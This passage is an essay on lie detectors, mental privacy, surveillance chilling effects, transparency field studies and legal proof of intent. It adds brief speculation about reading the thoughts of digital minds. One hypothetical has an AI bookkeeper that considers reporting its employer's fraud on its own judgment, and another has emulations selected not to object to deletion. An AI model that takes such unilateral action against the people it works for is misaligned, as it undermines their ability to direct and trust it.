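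The court still allowed voluntary tests if a lawyer was present, consent was recorded before a magistrate and an independent agency ran the test. The result can't be used as evidence, but anything the police find because of it can be, such as a buried knife. This seems a sensible way to use an unreliable instrument, because the police can check whether the knife is there.

### Eyes and faces

Newer tests need no electrodes or scanner. EyeDetect, made by the American company Converus, asks people to answer true-or-false questions on a screen while a camera tracks their pupils and eye movements. The theory is that lying takes more mental effort, which widens the pupils. Converus has claimed accuracy of 86% or more. Even at 86% accuracy for both liars and truth-tellers, if 5% of a company's job applicants were lying, about three quarters of those who failed would be honest. The 1988 Act covers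 devices similar to the polygraph, so most private employers in the United States can't use EyeDetect on their staff, but police forces and employers in other countries have bought it.

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with trials planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before a journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software would score their tiny facial movements for signs of deceit. An early test on about 30 people found the software roughly 76% accurate. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019 and answered 16 questions truthfully, it marked four answers as false. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, but the EU's courts gave him only some of them, partly to protect the commercial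 interests of the companies involved. Travellers would therefore have been unable to read the full evaluation of the test they faced.

Researchers often train and test lie detectors on people who are pretending. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* describes publicity for software that supposedly detected deception in courtroom videos, although the people in the videos were actors playing witnesses. Semrau's scans had the same weakness, since Laken's volunteers had "stolen" rings and watches at his request.

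### The leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

American officials still turn to the polygraph. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff in August 2026 to find out who had told journalists that the war with Iran was depleting American munitions. If exactly one of the 50 was the source, a test at the National Research Council's sensitive setting would have an 80% chance of catching that person and would also fail about 8 of the other 49. If the source was not among the 50, anyone who failed was innocent.

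Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), an opinion piece very critical of the defence secretary, adds that his team proposed random tests for more than 5,000 people in October 2025. At the same setting, about 800 loyal staff would fail if all 5,000 took one. The FBI's director reportedly ordered tests for more than two dozen staff, though a spokesman declined to comment (Lyn, 2026, *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers*). At the Justice Department, the attorney general's chief of staff reportedly gave political appointees 48 hours to confess to leaking or face possible lie detector tests, a threat that can produce a confession without a test.

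Some officials avoided polygraph tests. Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025) reported that the FBI's director had excused his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior officials from tests normally required for access to the most sensitive secrets. Bongino said he had met every background check requirement. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams 'nonsensical' report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*, an FBI spokesperson suggested that political appointees did not need the test, but several lawyers disagreed. According to Salon, an adviser to the defence secretary complained to the White House about the Pentagon's plans to test him in 2025, and the White House stopped them. Having a protector above the person ordering the test helped more than rank, which was not enough on its own. The acting head of the federal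 disaster agency reportedly had to take a test.

### What would change if the test were accurate

An accurate test would remove many of these problems. With the last test in the table, an agency would investigate about one loyal employee for every ten spies. Biting one's tongue would not defeat the test, and courts would have less reason to exclude the result. The agency could also safely publish the error rate, because it would no longer need to exaggerate the test's accuracy to frighten people. But somebody would first have to measure that rate on real lies, and Stranch doubted this was possible in Semrau's case. It might be easier with digital minds, because inspectors could run copies forward and see which ones did what they had denied planning.

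Even a perfect test of whether an employee believes he is lying could mislead if the questions were vague. A man who worries about what he told his wife would fail, while a colleague who leaked a document and considers it harmless would pass. The test also wouldn't show what someone believed in the past. Laken accepted that a scan shows only whether a person believes what he is saying now, so a man who had persuaded himself over the years that his billing was honest could pass. An inspector would need a saved copy of his mental state from the day he sent the bill, which didn't exist for Semrau but might for a digital mind.

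A more accurate lie detector would make it harder to refuse the test. At the sensitive setting, a loyal employee has a 16% chance of failing a polygraph, so he has a good, innocent reason to decline. If the test were almost never wrong, people would wonder what he was hiding. *Ahead of the Curve* asks why a jury shouldn't take such a refusal into account. Once people treat refusal as a sign of guilt, even those who simply value their privacy have to take the test, a process economists call unravelling. The right to refuse without punishment, which the 1988 Act gives most private employees, would therefore matter more if the test were accurate.

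The same author, who worries about repressive governments, suggests limiting accurate lie detection to random tests of officials for corruption. The idea is attractive, but the officials who would have to order these tests include those with the most reason to avoid them. An exemption from an accurate test would let a corrupt official keep his job, which is a stronger incentive than avoiding the discomfort of a polygraph and some risk of a false alarm.

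An accurate lie detector would make leak investigations fairer to the 49 Joint Staff members who had said nothing, but it would also always identify the one who had leaked, whether that person had endangered soldiers or told the public something it needed to know.

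## Arguments and studies on why inner privacy matters

Mental privacy is control over whether others learn one's thoughts, feelings and intentions from one's brain or internal states. One reason to value it is that it protects leakers who tell the public something it needs to know. Its defenders usually make at least one of four claims: people need room to make mistakes while they think, friendship and a sense of self depend on choosing what to share, political opposition forms in private, and a hidden inner life protects people from punishment for passing thoughts. Mind reading might threaten only some of these things.

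### Room for mistakes

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill complained that England was losing the work of promising but timid people, who were afraid to follow a bold line of thought in case it led to something irreligious or immoral. He believed that truth gains more from the errors of people who think for themselves than from the true opinions of people who hold them only because they don't let themselves think.

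Mill complained that social pressure makes people disguise their opinions without changing them. He wanted people to air those opinions rather than keep them secret, and he wanted others to tolerate them. His argument therefore supports privacy only where tolerance is missing.

The legal scholar Neil Richards defends "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read, think and communicate privately, and argues that new ideas often develop best away from public scrutiny. People who know that someone is watching what they read tend to drift towards the mainstream. A half-formed thought is also easy to misread. The payroll contractor might imagine abandoning the job in mid-June to work out what backups the client would need, and a client who read that thought could mistake it for a plan.

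But people often think well in front of others. Doctoral students show their supervisors bad drafts, and this usually helps, because a supervisor expects mistakes and doesn't punish them. So this claim seems to depend on how the reader reacts. The client could ignore everything except decisions, but the contractor would have to trust her to do so.

### Choosing what to share

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that we value privacy because it lets us keep different kinds of relationships. People behave differently with a spouse, an employer and an old friend, partly by controlling what each knows. Charles Fried had argued in 1970 that intimacy is sharing information about oneself that one doesn't share with everyone. On this view, someone whose mind was open to all would have no information to share only with friends.

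Jeffrey Reiman objected in 1976 that a patient may tell a psychoanalyst things that no lover knows, without the two becoming intimate. He thought intimacy depends on who cares about the information and to whom one cares to reveal it. Reiman instead valued privacy as a social practice through which other people recognize that a person's thoughts and body belong to that person.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity* (2017) argues that intimacy could survive even if brain scanners made everyone's mind completely transparent. Suppose your friend and your taxi driver both know your sexual fantasies, and you know that they know. You can still treat the two differently by discussing the fantasies only with your friend. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that a fact is common knowledge between two people only if each knows that the other knows it and they have signalled that they may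 mention it and reason from it. The fantasies would then be common knowledge only with your friend, and social norms could keep drivers from mentioning them. If people can maintain a variety of relationships in this way, Rachels was wrong to think that they need control over who knows what.

This resembles Thomas Nagel's example of the party where the reviewer and the writer avoid discussing the bad review, but Lippert-Rasmussen extends the idea to everything in a person's mind. The idea works best when knowing someone's thoughts does no harm in itself. Katharina Hadjimatheou objected that exhausted parents sometimes have thoughts that would damage their relationship with their children if the children knew of them. A rule against mentioning such a thought wouldn't help a child who had already read it. Lippert-Rasmussen thought this objection had considerable force, and suggested either limiting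 his claim to adults or accepting that the relationship would change but survive.

He gives a similar reply to the worry that nobody could have an authentic inner life if everyone could see it. Shame depends partly on how we compare with others, so it should weaken if everyone's embarrassing thoughts were visible. A transparent person would also keep some say over how others see her, because her thoughts would still need interpreting, just as people who know every line of a poem can still change each other's minds about what it means.

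Both replies assume that everyone can read everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that people can object to a state that alone decides whose private conversations to broadcast, even if they wouldn't mind universal exposure. A payroll contractor that can't read its client would also get no relief from comparison.

Some philosophers doubt that mind reading technology raises a new problem. According to *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy* (2017), it is hard to define a violation of a right to mental privacy without also condemning the ordinary mind reading we usually accept. We don't wrong a colleague by noticing from her face that she is bored. But she can try to look interested, and her face shows only a little of what she is thinking. Taking away that control seems a large enough change to matter, even if no sharp line separates a scanner from a good judge of faces.

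### Opposition and passing thoughts

A talk on mental privacy published by the University of Oxford opens with the historian J. B. Bury's remark that people can think whatever they choose as long as they conceal it. In *A History of Freedom of Thought* (1913), Bury considered this liberty of little value if people could not communicate their thoughts. Before anyone publicly protests against a government, someone usually has to confide in a friend, and the friend has to find a few more people. Police who could read minds would find dissidents before the dissidents found each other. Of the four claims, this one gives the strongest reason to fear mind reading by only one side. But the economist Timur Kuran's work suggests that it is also the most open to dispute when everybody can read everybody.

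The case for protecting passing thoughts rests on how common they are. In a 2014 study by Adam Radomsky and colleagues, 94% of 777 students in 13 countries reported at least one unwanted, intrusive thought in the previous three months. Suppose that half of a company's 10,000 employees have imagined hitting their manager, and that five of those will ever do it. A perfect mind reader would correctly identify all 5,000, but only one in 1,000 of them would be dangerous. Unlike a polygraph, it would make no errors about what people had thought, but an employer who treated the thought as a forecast of violence would be wrong about 4,995 people.

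*Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* says mind reading would raise a new question: whether to judge people by their thoughts or by their behaviour, since the two may differ. A company could promise to judge people only by what they do, but a manager who has read an employee's thought can't easily forget it when she decides on promotions, and the employee could rarely prove that it had influenced her. Secrecy protects people without anyone having to enforce a rule. If everybody could read everybody's mind, the manager would at least know that she had similar thoughts herself.

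### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting huge amounts of data from internet companies. Researchers have used the date to look for "chilling effects", in which people avoid something legal because they fear that someone is watching.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", chosen from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles had more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell about 19% after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

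Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them, because a simple average can't distinguish a sudden fall from a slow decline. He did the same for other groups of articles.

| Pages | Sudden fall in June 2013, as a share of May's views |
|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | 34% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | 24% |
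| The 30 most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles | 26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney removed the Hamas article because wars in Gaza distorted its figures. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a month without a major war. Views of the remaining articles rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward.

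The comparison groups make the effect look much smaller than the 34% in the first row. Since views across all of English Wikipedia fell by 15%, Penney attributes only about 11 points of the 26% drop to something specific to terrorism articles. Views of the security articles fell by 19%, but that drop disappears after correcting for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's. The same correction barely changes the drop for the 30 terrorism articles. Infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge", showed no effect.

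The remaining gap may have causes other than fear. An article on Strategic Study India (2016) suggested that months of news about government surveillance might have distracted people from terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had also presumably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the fall could have been a return to normal. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the study's care but pointed out that its article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a long decline better than a sudden drop, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

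Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly towards "unlikely". He could not tell where the readers lived, whether people who stopped reading the articles found the same information elsewhere, or whether the effect lasted beyond August 2014. The study is reasonable evidence that some people avoided these pages, but the number who did so out of fear is very uncertain.

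### Searches that might cause trouble

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches around the same date. According to their paper's abstract, reproduced on The Living Library, they used data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters scored each term for sensitivity, including whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government. The terms included the Homeland Security list and, Priceonomics reports, about 50 relatively neutral ones added for comparison.

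People searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney reports a 5% fall, while one draft of the paper reports roughly 10%. According to Priceonomics, people in other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. Distraction by the news can't easily explain the drop in foreign searches for "escorts", but fear that a foreign government was collecting embarrassing facts might. It is odd, though, that Americans felt no such fear.

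Even the larger estimate is modest. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had "stopped searching on forbidden words" a "wild exaggeration" and noted that total search volume kept growing. Google's data are also hard to check. According to IZA World of Labor, Google does not describe its method well enough or publish versions of it and can't always locate searchers correctly, and the meaning of a keyword can change over time. Tucker wrote in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that there were many possible reasons to expect no effect. Data like these can easily show a small effect by accident, so the similar result from Wikipedia, which publishes much better records, makes the finding considerably more credible.

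### Informers in East Germany

Surveillance in East Germany was much more intrusive. By 1989 the Stasi, the country's secret police, had roughly 189,000 unofficial informers in a population of about 16 million. Many of them reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) used regional differences in the number of Stasi spies to estimate how surveillance affected people after Germany reunified. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. So the researchers compared places on either side of regional borders, where the number of spies could jump for administrative reasons while most other conditions changed gradually. They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the number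 of spies but should affect later trust and income only through that number.

They found that in places with a higher density of spies, people trusted each other and their institutions less long after the Stasi had gone. People there also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less often self-employed. The paper describes the effects as "substantial and long-lasting". An earlier draft, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), estimated the economic effects with a different method, which removes lasting differences between counties. It also found less self-employment and more unemployment, as well as fewer patents per person and larger population losses.

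The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but both could fail in some of the same ways. Places on opposite sides of a regional border may have differed in more than their number of spies, such as in how local officials ran the economy. The population loss also complicates the finding on trust, because if trusting or enterprising people were more likely to leave heavily watched counties, some of the difference between counties reflects who stayed.

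It is also unclear how much of the damage came from loss of privacy. People in East Germany could lose their jobs or go to prison because of a report, and after 1991 they could read their files and find out which friend had written it. Betrayal by a friend might destroy trust even if the friend had reported nothing secret. A mind-reading machine would not betray anyone in this way, although the punishments could be just as bad. The study therefore gives good evidence that a dense network of informers harms a society for decades, but much weaker evidence about inspection by machines.

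### Opinions that everyone hides

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran described a drawback of privacy that its defenders tend to overlook. People can misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. If most people dislike a regime but pretend to support it, each sees only the others' pretence and concludes that opposition is hopeless. This can keep an unpopular government in power for years.

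Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe describes ten people, each of whom will oppose the government in public once a large enough share of the population already does. Their thresholds are 0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The person at 0% protests, which brings the share to 10%, and nobody else joins. Suppose one of the people at 20% has a bad day and her threshold falls to 10%. She joins, which brings the share to 20%, so the next person joins, and the protest grows until nine of the ten are protesting. Only one person's threshold has changed, and an outsider who couldn't see the thresholds would have had no warning.

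If the ten could read one another's minds, they could protest without the bad day. Even with the original thresholds, everyone could see that nine of them would be willing to protest if the other eight did, so those nine could start together. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in roughly the same way.

But a government that could also read them would see the same thresholds. It could arrest the one person willing to start alone, then watch for anyone else whose threshold fell to zero. If only the government could read minds, the other nine would never learn how close they had come. Mutual readability might end a tyranny if citizens could act on what they saw before the police did, but otherwise it would help the tyrant.

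Kuran's account fits 1989 well. In a poll early the next year, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them, and only 5% said they had expected it. Still, private opinions are hard to establish afterwards, because people who supported the old government have a new reason to lie. The Soviet Union's decision not to send troops also made protest much safer, so people might have changed how they acted even if they had hidden little of what they thought.

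Dictators may also be genuinely popular. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) estimated support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015 with a method that hides each person's answer. They asked people how many items on a list they supported, and only some people's lists included Putin. Comparing the two groups' average counts put his support at about 80%, within ten points of the result from asking directly. Mind reading would have shown the Russians who didn't support him that they really were a minority.

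Mill's complaint about disguised opinions and Kuran's theory both suggest that a private space in which to disagree does little good if everybody stays in it. Kuran also argued that people may stop thinking of an objection if nobody hears it for long enough. Lichter and colleagues' results suggest that informers contribute to this by reducing trust, since people who don't trust their neighbours won't tell them what they think.

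### What carries over to digital minds

The subjects of all these studies thought someone might be watching their conduct, not reading their thoughts. A nervous Wikipedia reader could avoid the article on dirty bombs and still wonder how dirty bombs work. If she knew that someone could read her mind, she would have to avoid the thought itself, which is much harder. She might also avoid the news and certain friends to keep from thinking about it. This suggests that mind reading would have a wider chilling effect than surveillance, but that is a guess.

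The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney quotes, points out that no one can know for certain what people would have said without government surveillance. Digital minds would allow a much better test. An employer could tell 50 of 100 copies of an emulated researcher that she will read their thoughts, then compare the ideas the two groups propose. The other 50 would have to believe they were unobserved, though, and emulations that had been through staged loyalty tests might not.

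An emulation would presumably inherit its original's shame and need for friends, so the claims about selfhood and intimacy would apply to it much as they do to people. An AI system need not have either, and its developers might build it not to object to being read, just as Shulman imagined selecting emulations that do not object to deletion. Being read would not embarrass such a system, so Lippert-Rasmussen's norms about what people may mention would have little to protect.

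Even an AI that isn't embarrassed to have its thoughts read needs room to make mistakes. If developers train it to avoid thoughts that look bad, they may discourage useful ones too. For example, an AI contractor that imagines walking out in order to plan the backups might stop doing so and deliver a worse system.

Even a mind that is indifferent to being read can be harmed by what the reader does next. A client might still dismiss a contractor for a passing thought. An AI bookkeeper that discovered its employer's fraud and considered reporting it would have no chance to do so if the employer read its thoughts first. This would hurt the fraud's victims even if the bookkeeper didn't mind being read.

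## Field studies of radical transparency

Much of the harm that defenders of privacy describe comes from watchers whom nobody can watch back. One remedy is to hide more from them, and another, which the science fiction writer David Brin proposed, is to watch them in return.

### Two accounts of trust

Brin (1998), in *The Transparent Society*, asks readers to compare two cities full of cameras. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen can see them in the second, which also has cameras in police headquarters but none in many indoor places. Brin calls the second arrangement "reciprocal transparency". He fears that laws restricting information would bind ordinary people, while governments, criminals and the rich would still find ways to watch. In his later essay *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin argued that markets, science and democracy flourish in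 proportion to how much their participants know, and on this account people can trust each other because they can check on each other.

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that the case for mutual transparency ignores differences in power. A police officer who sees your identity card can look you up in official databases, but knowing the officer's name gives you no comparable power over him.

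The online essay *What If We Could Monitor Human Intent?* extends radical transparency to minds. Devices would constantly scan the intentions of powerful people such as politicians, judges and company heads. Everyone else's device would stay silent unless it detected a plan for something like violence or large-scale fraud. One reader expected the powerful to scan everybody else instead, and job applicants to have to "consent". Another replied that employers could already demand applicants' Facebook passwords, and most don't. Some well-connected officials have avoided polygraph tests, which supports the first reader's view.

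In a rival account, trust means relying on people without checking them. Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) describes trusting someone as letting them look after something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it. If the payroll client reads the contractor's file every evening, she relies on her own reading and leaves the contractor little discretion to use well. Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that demands for complete openness can encourage evasion and half-truths, because people who expect publicity say what is safe.

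When others can see them, people should work better and deal more fairly if Brin is right, but use less judgement and hide more if Baier and O'Neill are right.

### A curtain in a factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied one of the world's largest mobile phone factories, in southern China. Managers could see across halls as long as football fields, and the colour of each worker's hat showed their job. He placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers and told only three senior managers who they were.

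Colleagues soon taught the students two ways to do the same task. For example, the official way to put bar codes on chip covers was to apply the stickers one at a time and scan each finished board. The workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, which one student thought made applying them at least four times as fast. When a supervisor came near, the workers went back to the official way. They earned a flat wage per shift, so the shortcuts brought them no extra money. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers hid the shortcuts because explaining them to managers took time and could get the workers into trouble.

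One worker remarked that her line would be much more productive if curtains closed it off completely. Bernstein had been planning to make the lines more visible, but he tried her idea instead. The factory had about 16 lines making wireless data cards, each with a day team and a night team. He randomly chose two lines (four teams) to work behind curtains for five months and compared them with the other 28 teams.

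The curtained teams went from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the others went from 219 to 218, a relative gain of about 12%. Estimates that account for lasting differences between lines are smaller, as low as 7%. The night teams improved even more, although they thought the curtains were for the day shift, which suggests that workers weren't just trying harder because they knew researchers were studying them. However, only two lines had curtains, so something specific to those lines could explain part of the gain.

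Behind the curtain, workers learned each other's jobs and moved around to clear bottlenecks. They had the English error messages on their computers translated so they could fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer. They also put live production figures on screens the whole team could see, so the curtain made the line more transparent to the people working on it.

Managers could still walk in, and the company's computers still recorded each line's output. The curtain hid how people worked but not what they produced. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and many people came to see what was different. This supports Baier's account, with the qualification that the managers gave the workers more discretion but could still check the results.

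### Central bankers on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later new ones too, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned that such a record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

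Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. When they discussed interest rates, each member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. They apparently argued less and read more from prepared notes.

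Some of this could reflect changes in the economy, or the light editing of transcripts that began after 1993. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a member with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the pre-1993 average.

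| Measure | Report on the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in their reports on the economy, which they could prepare in advance, and a narrower range in the debate. Hansen and colleagues conclude that openness made them better prepared but more conformist. To find out which effect mattered more, they measured whether the topics one member raised later appeared in what others said. By this measure, newcomers gained influence over the whole committee and over Greenspan, so better preparation seems to have helped at least as much as conformity hurt.

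Hansen and colleagues' finding about influence is the best evidence here for Brin's side, but it is limited. A newcomer who guessed what Greenspan would talk about next could score as well on their measure as one who persuaded him. They also say that greater influence does not by itself show that monetary policy improved.

They recommend making public only the part of a meeting that benefits from openness, and give the Bank of England as an example. Its committee debates freely on the first day of its meetings and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after an eight-year delay.

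### Recorded meetings at Bridgewater

The American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates has gone much further than the Federal Reserve. It records most of its meetings so that employees can listen to them, and colleagues openly rate each other. Ray Dalio credits this openness for much of the firm's success, but as its founder he is not a neutral source.

Independent accounts of Bridgewater, Ray Dalio's hedge fund, disagree. Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey, in *An Everyone Culture* (2016), describe a workplace where people learn by discussing their mistakes openly. The journalist Rob Copeland, in *The Fund* (2023), describes a fearful one, and reports that the firm adjusted its rating system so that criticism from colleagues could not lower Dalio's standing. Dalio has dismissed Copeland's book as inaccurate.

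None of these accounts includes anything like Bernstein's 28 comparison teams. Bridgewater's profits could have come from its trading methods, and its employees choose to join and can leave if they dislike being recorded. Bridgewater shows that a firm can run this way for decades with people who opt in, but it doesn't show how openness would affect people who had no choice.

### Incomes and pay

Norway's tax records were already public by law, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so anyone could look up a neighbour's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer people before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Richer people may have become happier, poorer people less happy, or both.

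Perez-Truglia found suggestive evidence that part of the effect came from people changing their beliefs about where their income ranked. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that shame would weaken if everyone's mind were visible. That may be true of shame about unwanted thoughts, because people would discover that nearly everyone has them. But someone who looks up his neighbours' incomes and finds that he earns less than most of them gets no such relief. Readable minds would probably reveal both shared traits and unfavourable comparisons.

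Openness also had benefits. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015) estimated that business owners reported about 3% more income in places where online publication increased access the most. Norway then found a way to reduce snooping. From 2014, according to the American Economic Association, people could find out who had searched for their records. This seems consistent with Brin's view of transparency, since it exposes the people searching as well as those they look up.

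*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2021) studied American state laws that protect workers' right to ask what their colleagues earn. These laws lowered wages by about 2% overall.

Suppose a firm pays ten programmers $60,000 each, and each is worth $70,000 to it. One asks for $65,000 and threatens to leave. If pay is secret, the firm gives her the extra $5,000, because losing her would cost it $10,000. If pay is open and the other nine would demand the same raise, agreeing would cost $50,000, so the firm would rather lose her. Openness makes the firm's refusal credible, and programmers who understand this will ask for less. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson found that the fall in pay was smaller where workers already had little individual bargaining power, as under a union agreement.

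*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), an earlier version of the work, studied online markets for temporary, low-skilled jobs. Wages were more equal but lower when workers could see each other's pay, and in a field experiment pay transparency raised employers' profits by 27%. A thousand copies of one emulated contractor might face an extreme form of this problem. They would be equally good at the job, and if they could read each other's minds, a client could not secretly pay one more than the others.

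### Who could see whom

| Case | What people could see | Who could see it | Was it mutual? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factory | How people worked, until curtains hid it | Managers | No | Output rose 7–12% after the curtains went up |
| US central bank | Debate, after five years | Anyone | No | Fewer questions, more numbers, more influence for newcomers |
| Bridgewater | Debate | Employees | Officially yes | None |
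| Norway | Incomes | Anyone | Yes | Happiness gap grew 29% |
| US pay laws | Pay | Colleagues who asked | Only between workers | Wages fell about 2% |

Mutual visibility affected people unequally. In Norway everyone could look up everyone else, and the poor still fared worse than the rich. The American laws let workers see each other's pay but not the most their employer would have paid, and the employer gained. Both results fit Schneier's point that the same information can be worth more to one side than to the other.

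The two measured cases of open deliberation had different results. In the factory, powerful people watched weaker ones, and this did harm. At the Federal Reserve, the public could read what powerful people had said, and the results were mixed but arguably good. This is roughly what Brin would expect, but the cases also differ in other ways, including timing. A factory manager could scold a worker on the spot, while nobody outside the committee could read a transcript for five years.

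These studies show how people behaved when others could see them, but none was designed to measure trust. The effects of openness on trust might take much longer to appear.

### Why opening thought is different

The factory workers and central bankers could all keep some of their thinking private. Committee members could test a doubtful idea before the meeting and present only the finished version. The workers kept an hourly output chart for managers that always showed them on target. A readable mind lacks this privacy, because the reader can see unfinished thoughts as well as the final statement.

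Letting managers read workers' minds could be an improvement on only watching them. Workers wasted time hiding their shortcuts, and managers who saw a worker break a rule couldn't see that she had a good reason. Reading her mind would have shown them that the shortcut was faster and why she thought it was safe. But Bernstein found that middle managers also had little incentive to allow experiments, which put the day's output at risk. A manager who understood the shortcut might still have forbidden it.

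The payroll client could treat her contractor as the Bank of England treats its committee. She could read the contractor's finished plan and reasons and test the software it delivers, without inspecting its working thoughts. The contractor could also ask for a log of every time someone opens its file, like the one Norwegians got for their tax records.

A client might offer to keep a contractor's working thoughts sealed until the job is over, but the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Members of its policy committee changed how they spoke after 1993, even though nobody would read their words for five years. They had spoken more freely when they thought the tapes were gone. A contractor whose complete state is saved every few minutes is in a similar position, and it would probably need proof that the client had deleted the files.

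## Court doctrine and cases on proof of intent

Courts routinely decide what someone intended without a direct record of that person's thoughts. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove *mens rea*, the mental element, as well as a forbidden act. In contract disputes, judges mostly ignore what the parties privately meant. Both practices developed when people could not read each other's minds, but only some of the reasons for them depend on that limit.

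### Planks on a bike trail

In 1962 the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code, which distinguishes four guilty states of mind. By 1983, 36 American states had largely replaced their own criminal codes with it. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of John, who drops wooden planks on a bike trail, where two cyclists crash. The last column of the table gives invented evidence from which a jury might infer each state of mind.

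| State | What it means for John | What might suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wanted cyclists to crash | He laid the planks just past a blind bend and stayed to watch |
| Knowledge | He wanted something else, but was practically certain that cyclists would crash | He left the planks to save himself a walk, with a race coming down the trail |
| Recklessness | He was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it | He knew people cycled there, looked back at the planks and went off to start his carpentry |
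| Negligence | He was unaware of the risk but should have noticed it | He tied the load carelessly and never looked round |

If John took every care and the planks fell anyway, he is blameless. If the planks killed a cyclist, John would be guilty of murder under the Code if he acted purposely or knowingly, of manslaughter if he acted recklessly, and of a lesser crime if he acted negligently.

Shen and colleagues say that jurors who try to work out what a person was thinking end up asking what they would have been thinking in that person's place. This is a reasonable method when the person is doing something familiar, such as carrying planks, but it would probably work badly for an AI system whose mind is nothing like a juror's.

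An inspector could tell the jury whether John wanted the crash, and perhaps how sure he was that it would happen. But the Code gives no figure for "practically certain", so if she found that he was 90% sure, the jury would still have to choose between knowledge and recklessness. She could help least with negligence. She could tell the jury that he didn't notice the risk, but whether he should have noticed it depends on what a reasonable person would do.

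### Jurors who know what John was thinking

Shen and colleagues gave 201 people 30 short stories each about a character named John. For each story, participants classified John's state of mind as one of the four in the Model Penal Code (purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent) or as blameless, with the definitions on the screen throughout. They recognized blameless stories 88% of the time and purposeful ones 78%, but they were right about only 50% of the knowing stories, 48% of the negligent ones and 40% of the reckless ones. Someone guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time. Nine criminal law professors, who sorted all 150 stories, were right 84% of the time.

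The stories stated John's state of mind outright, for example that he was "aware that there is a substantial risk". So the participants had roughly the information a perfect mind reader could give a jury, and they still misclassified half of the knowing stories. Real jurors can discuss a case and might do better, but they also have to infer what the defendant was thinking before they can classify it.

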